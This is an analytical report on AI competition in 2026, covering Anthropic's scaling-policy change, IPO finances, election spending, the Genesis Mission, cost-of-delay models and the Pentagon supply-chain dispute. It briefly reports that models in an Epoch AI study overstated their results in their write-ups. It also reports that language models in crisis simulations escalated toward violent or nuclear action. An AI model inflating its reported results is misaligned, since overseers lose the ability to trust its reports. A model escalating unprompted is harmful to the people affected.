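Anthropic's promise was more specific and covered its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set the safeguards required for a given degree of capability. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needed stronger protection against theft and misuse than an ordinary chatbot.

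PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of Anthropic's safety policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever scaling outran the safety procedures. The policy affected the company's behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. But it never announced a pause in training under the policy.

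Anthropic replaced the commitment on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic holds back | Its safeguards lag behind its models' capabilities | Its leaders think it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| What rivals' behaviour changes | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | A rival that catches up can release Anthropic from the duty to delay |
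| Safeguards across the industry | Anthropic hopes others will copy its policy | Anthropic publishes recommendations separately from what it will do alone |
| Information for outsiders | The policy and evaluations of models | Also a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with some external review |

Anthropic's old promise had exceptions, although Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical commentary, describes it as categorical, with no judgement call required. The 2023 policy already allowed looser rules if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without them, provided Anthropic publicly admitted the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 brought this exception closer to being the normal rule.

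Anthropic's reason was that its rivals would continue. In a passage that Mentat quotes, it argued that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". It said the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

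This is the same argument for racing as in both payoff tables in the first section, where A does better by racing if B races. It is sound only if rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic. If they partly follow Anthropic's pace, as players in the 2026 experiment seemed to follow their opponents, then Anthropic adds to the pressure it cites as its reason for continuing.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's models making the world safer on balance. That may be true, but the company profits from believing it, and outsiders can't easily check it.

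Critics mostly object that the change weakens promises in general. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitment, and that some now regard every safety promise from an AI company as worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This is a serious problem in a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. It is harder to expect restraint from a rival that withdrew its last promise after less than two and a half years.

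Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it would break in a crisis is worse than a weaker one it would keep. Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant to keep what had worked and to make the company more open about its decisions. Regular risk reports could be more useful to a regulator than a pledge with vague triggers, but they inform the public about a danger without obliging the company to stop.

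The new condition closely resembles the leader's choice in the 2013 model, where a team's lead limits how much safety it can choose. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic may never think its lead is large enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### What a delay would cost

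Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But it had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed computing capacity that it had bought at high prices under short-term contracts. Anthropic would still have made an operating profit without the $2 billion it was charged for matching employees' donations to charity. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is mostly an accounting charge and is a poor measure of how the business performed.

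The future commitments are far larger. An amended filing of 10 November put them at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest extending to 2045.

These contracts make a long delay expensive in five steps.

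1. Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere.
2. It owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, as Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains.
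3. Its customers are much freer. Business customers who pay by use brought in about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
4. If Anthropic delays a new model, rivals with better or cheaper ones can take those customers. Price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.
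5. The lost revenue comes almost entirely out of profit, because the bills stay the same. If a delay had cost Anthropic 10% of its third-quarter revenue, its operating loss would have grown from about $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

A slowdown could also make it harder for Anthropic to borrow. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but part of it depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Both companies supply Anthropic, own shares in it and lend to it, so they gain in several ways when it grows.

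The $900.9 billion overstates the pressure, though. It includes contracts that Anthropic can end early. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, for instance, could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it owes over the next year. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts.

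A company that postpones training can use the idle chips to serve customers. This could even save Anthropic money while it is paying high prices for short-term capacity. The harm comes later, when rivals release better models. Anthropic could therefore withstand a delay of weeks, and in the autumn of 2026 it took some limited steps to slow down. A year's delay while OpenAI and Google continued would be much more dangerous for it.

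OpenAI's costs are harder to judge from outside. By June it had filed a draft prospectus, but only confidentially, according to Parekh (2026) in the commentator's newsletter *AI*.

### Shareholders and control

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Including the extra shares that the banks bought, the offering totaled 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. OpenAI plans to follow, and Parekh expects it to list in 2027.

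New shareholders in Anthropic can't simply vote out managers who decide to pause. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

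Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who own shares. OpenAI's staff had a similar stake in 2023, when their threat to leave defeated a board that had full legal control. Anthropic's structure protects its founders from this pressure only as long as they want to hold back and enough employees stay.

The filing also gives an unusually clear example of a hazard externality. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so most of the damage from such an accident would fall on people who had never invested in the company.

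Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company told investors that pacing has to apply to the whole industry, and that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The filing is a legal document that lists everything that might go wrong, rather than a plan. But if Anthropic believes it would lose without recursive self-improvement, it has a commercial reason to pursue one of the developments its own staff consider most dangerous.

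### The race to the top

Amodei's defence is that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Published safety techniques can also spread because other companies find them useful.

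Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence about recruitment is his own account, which no outsider can check, so some public cases offer a better test.

The best example for him is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and California has since made them compulsory for large developers. Anthropic went first, but it wasn't the only reason the practice spread, since governments and outside researchers were asking for the same thing.

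Both companies kept their documents, tests and named thresholds but weakened the promise to pause, which was the most expensive part. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic weakened its own commitment ten months later.

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic had given up the chance to be first, and no competitor followed its example.

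These cases fit the rule that a practice spreads when it brings a company more in staff, customers or reputation than it costs. Publishing a policy costs little and looks good to recruits, but a long pause could cost billions, which no recruiting advantage is likely to make up for. The race to the top can therefore raise the standard of ordinary safety work, but it probably can't produce a large slowdown by itself.

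Anthropic's influence on its rivals also depends on a reputation for safety that it may be losing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the safety movement that helped create it. If job candidates who care about safety stop seeing Anthropic as different, their choice of employer will no longer put pressure on its rivals. Some principles also repel customers, as when Anthropic's limits on military use cost it business with the US government.

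### Political spending in the 2026 elections

Both companies' positions make more sense if a law could bind their rivals too. People with money in AI spent heavily on the 2026 US elections to influence whether such a law would pass. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026) describes the industry as a major new force in politics.

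Leading the Future, the best-known group against strict regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Groups like this wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Their supporters argue that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. But state laws were the main binding rules on frontier developers in the United States, so blocking them without a strong federal law would leave each company to restrain itself.

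Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with its complaint about weak regulation, though critics accuse it of wanting rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Money from both camps also went into state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

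The industry's super PACs had a larger budget than their opponents but did not win a clear victory. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October they were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked AI. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it was on the winning side and had an interest in saying so. The defeat in South Carolina may have had little to do with AI. Even so, legislators now have less reason to fear that they will lose their seats if they support a safety law.

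## The Genesis Mission and the value of AI for research and modelling

Governments want faster AI development partly because AI could speed up research. This benefit is harder to argue against than profit because it includes cures for diseases. The US government is pursuing this research benefit through the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 through the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order says America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

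### What the programme builds

The order tells the department to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would combine its supercomputers, decades of federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers could then work in a loop:

1. An AI model trained on scientific data proposes candidates, such as new alloys for a fusion reactor.
2. A supercomputer simulates how each candidate would behave.
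3. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones.
4. The model learns from the results and proposes better candidates.

AI can also speed up simulations. A conventional simulation solves physical equations step by step, which can take days. Researchers can instead train a neural network on many finished simulations to predict the result of a new one much faster. Its predictions may be wrong for conditions unlike those in its training data, so important results still need a full simulation. One Genesis project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours.

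According to the Department of Energy (2026), all 17 of its national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission. So do five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the department. The signatories listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, chip companies such as NVIDIA and AMD, and cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. The memorandums committed them to little, and some had only expressed interest in working with the department.

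The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Progress will be hard to measure, and so far the Department of Energy can mostly report activity rather than results. Its *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued for the programme's first anniversary, lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help.

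A lack of money has limited the programme more than any concern about safety has. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work. The $5 billion committed by agencies is less than 1% of the $745 billion that big tech companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

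Some of the money may also come at the expense of other science. Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, the programme's director, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, the net gain to science is smaller than it appears from the programme's results alone.

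### Medicine and nuclear weapons in one programme

The same national laboratories do civilian science and weapons work. Lawrence Livermore, for instance, simulates the climate, new materials and fusion. It also models nuclear weapons, because the United States halted explosive tests in 1992 and has since relied on computers to judge whether its ageing weapons would still work. In *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, Livermore's explanation of Genesis for the public, the laboratory's head of weapons simulation talked about using AI to find antibodies against COVID-19.

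The expanded list of research challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* includes childhood cancer, drug discovery and fusion power, as well as the design of nuclear weapons. Nine of the 33 challenges come under national security, and six of those deal with nuclear weapons or nuclear materials. In one, AI agents would help cut the time it takes to develop conventional and nuclear weapon components "from years to months". In another, AI would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium, using much the same loop of models, simulations and robotic laboratories that could find an alloy for a fusion reactor.

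The first working demonstration of the platform was in weapons development. In May 2026, NNSA scientists twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah. They had designed it with AI and two supercomputers and made it partly by 3D printing. The agency says this was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing (NNSA, 2026). It doesn't say how much of the saving came from AI rather than 3D printing, and a proof of concept doesn't have to pass the checks that a real weapon does.

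This overlap makes it hard to write a limit on "dangerous" AI. A ban on using AI to design weapons would not restrict medical research, but inspectors would have to enter classified laboratories to verify compliance. A limit on hardware would be easier to verify, but it would affect both civilian and military work because they use the same kinds of machine.

Aguirre's cap on computing power would mainly restrict the largest general-purpose models. That would suit people who worry about losing control of AI. Many smaller scientific models could continue, but so could a small model trained only to design weapon parts. AI can be dangerous because people might lose control of it or because it could help them build weapons, and a rule written to address one of these dangers can easily miss the other.

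The word "superintelligence" has become less useful for drafting rules. The executive order used the term artificial intelligence, but the department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, and applies that term to ordinary research projects. A law or treaty that banned superintelligence without carefully defining it could seem to ban a government programme for cancer research.

### What capable AI has done for science

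The clearest scientific result of 2026 came from outside Genesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Mathematicians had already proved many other theorems that assume the hypothesis.

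The system that helped find the proof was a frontier model that companies also use to write software, which weakens the hope that narrow scientific tools could provide most of the benefit of AI. A limit on such models would therefore also hold back scientific research. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check an answer in hours or days. A new drug has to go through trials in patients. The department says a drug can take more than ten years to reach patients, and it aims to halve that time within a decade. A more capable model may suggest better drugs without making the trials much shorter.

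### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research is a special case because it can lead to recursive self-improvement. Unlike a model that finds a better battery, a model that improves AI may help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so the reward can compound.

Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next generations take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on. A rival that follows the same path six months later is at first no more than one generation behind. By month 34, the leader has finished seven generations and the rival only three. But if each generation is also 1.5 times as hard to develop as the last, each still takes 12 months and the rival never falls more than one generation behind. Shortages of chips or electricity could also keep the gap from widening.

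AI is closer to doing some parts of this research than others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

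Epoch AI, a research group, got a much less impressive result the same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

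These findings are compatible. Choosing the next experiment on a set task is a different ability from having an idea that makes the task easier. A developer can profit from the first ability straight away, because experiments use a lot of expensive computing power. Compounding of the kind in the example probably needs some of the second ability too, or at least a very large number of small improvements. Epoch AI's result is a good reason to doubt that AI could run a research programme alone in October 2026, but that may soon change if progress continues at the pace Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

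The prospect already affects incentives. A developer that expects its research gains to compound stands to lose more than current sales from a six-month delay, and a government may fear that a rival's lead will turn into military dominance. Some AI companies have therefore proposed limiting the speed of this kind of research in particular.

### The argument that delay costs lives

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this argument from the point of view of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is old age and disease.

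In his simplest model, people have on average about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a young adult, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of surviving its arrival is greater than 40/1,400, or about 3%, which means the risk of it killing everyone could be as high as 97%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk. His simple model values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one, and compares building superintelligence now with never building it. His later models allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less. Under many settings of those models, the best course is to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. In reply to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong,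 he wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is one of the people this argument is meant to help. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society decides how many years to use AI before stopping and living on its gains.

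Another year is worth the risk if 10% more consumption is worth more to people than 1% of the value of being alive. Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% / 1%). In the United States the ratio is now about 6, because regulators value a life at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is roughly $40,000 a year.

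As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the figure rises from 6 towards 10. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, the benefit of extra consumption fades much faster.

If c is consumption relative to today's level, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c) times consumption when γ is 1. It reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. People would then consume 55 times as much as today, but the total risk of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When γ is 2, the formula is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. Society should stop after four and a half years in that case, with a total risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

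So a small change in an assumption about human preferences lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. The difference is even greater if AI causes explosive growth. If γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify almost any risk. But well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so a rich society has little to gain from getting richer.

Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates, and this changes the answer again. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting under some simple assumptions. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. People discount future well-being by 1% a year, and a year of life is again worth 6 times consumption at the start. AI raises growth to 10%, halves the death rate, or does both.

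| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, faster growth alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one at every level of risk aversion. This is because extra money loses value as people get richer, while an extra year of life in this model does not. Jones reaches the same conclusion. So for anyone unwilling to gamble much for money, the case for accepting a high risk depends mostly on medicine.

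These calculations compare AI at a fixed level of risk with no AI, and leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's extension, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause to the model, and a correction from August 2025 shows that some delay is best in certain cases. The model also assumes a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests, so it leaves out the hazard externality.

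### What a delay has to achieve

The main reply to the cost-of-delay argument is that extinction would permanently end the benefits of AI, which a delay would only postpone. This doesn't settle the matter by itself, because people who die during the delay also lose those benefits permanently, but the two losses can be compared.

In the case most favourable to speed, superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented, while extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 60 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.07 points would be enough.

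This comparison supports a short delay more easily than a long one. In the favourable case, a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 7 percentage points, which is impossible for someone who puts the risk at 5%. Someone who puts it at 30% and thinks ten years of research could halve it should support the pause, even without counting future generations. If future generations count, a much smaller reduction justifies the same delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

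The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Supporters of speed argue that researchers learn most about safety by working with the most capable models, and that less careful developers would use the time to catch up. Supporters of delay expect safety research and government oversight to improve while capabilities stay the same.

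## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

Governments influence AI developers as customers as well as regulators. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, while competitors signed contracts on terms closer to what the department wanted. The two restrictions wouldn't have slowed anyone's research, but the case is a rare chance to see what a developer loses by restraining itself when its competitors don't.

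### What armed forces want from more capable AI

Much of the military demand is for faster analysis. Intelligence agencies collect more images, recordings and documents than their staff can examine, and a language model can translate, sort and summarise them. Planners want help comparing courses of action, and officers can use models to play the enemy in war games. Cyber units want AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in software. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

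Armed forces also want autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need the link.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces, including those that handle nuclear weapons. AI would mainly interpret the information so that commanders could decide sooner. Defence contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to attack a target, and several have partnered with AI companies. An army can win a battle by deciding a few minutes before its enemy does, so a government could want such tools without expecting a decisive strategic advantage.

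Models that are good at analysis may still be unfit to act alone. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a 2024 experiment in which five language models made decisions for countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models got similar results and found that better reasoning didn't remove the problem. Both studies used simulations, and today's models are much more capable, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such a choice. But they show why a developer might want to test a model for escalation before a military relies on it.

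### The negotiations and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

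Amodei had a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". A better model could eventually resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but it would worsen the surveillance problem, which only a change in the law could solve.

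Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

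Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

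### What the designation does to a company

Congress passed the supply-chain laws to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. A department that finds such a risk can stop buying from the supplier and bar its contractors from using the supplier's products in work for the department. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025, before the dispute.

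The Pentagon contract brought in at most about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The risk of losing other customers was far more serious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

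Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had good reason to make its losses look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. A court suspended most of the measures within a month, which prevented the worst of the damage.

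The designation is also legally narrower than Hegseth's post on X. Government lawyers said in court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In practice, a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude than to keep its Pentagon work separate. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome now advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

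### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with different routes for appeal, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply-chain law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might sabotage the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
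| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance were enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her reasoning had four main steps.

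1. Anthropic's public comments on the limits of military AI were protected speech, even though they arose from a contract negotiation.
2. The government's measures were severe enough to deter other companies from speaking out.
3. Officials linked the punishment to the speech. Hegseth complained of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.
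4. The government couldn't show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

Lin also rejected the security argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and it can't see what military users ask. The government's lawyers then dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and was free to choose another supplier.

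The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April its three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because they didn't want to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict (*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision to designate Anthropic a supply risk. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and government users had run into such refusals more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the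 designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. One concerns adversaries, and it is hard to call an American company with a top-secret clearance an adversary, while the other covers "any person". But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic quickly worked to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation. Her ruling is convincing about the government's motive, since officials announced it. The appeals court has a reasonable point that a military needs to know in advance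 what its software will refuse to do, though this concern applies to some degree to every company's models.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case on 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

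### The case for leaving the decision to the government

The government's main argument is that elected officials, and the people they appoint, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time, which would work poorly during a battle.

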